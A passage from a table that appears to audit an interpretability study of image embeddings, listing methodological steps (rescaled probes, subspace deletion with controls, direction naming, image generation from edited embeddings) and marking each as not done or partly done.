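| 6. Train rescaled probes on the removed part alone | Not done |
| 7. Delete the subspace, with mean replacement, controls of equal variance and varied tasks | Partly done, with projection to zero, an equal number of random directions, ImageNet classification and caption similarity |
| 8. Measure predictive sensitivity with several readouts | Not done |
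| 9. Name the directions, with random directions as a baseline | Partly done; the researchers inspected top images without a baseline |
| 10. Generate pictures from edited and unedited embeddings | Not done |
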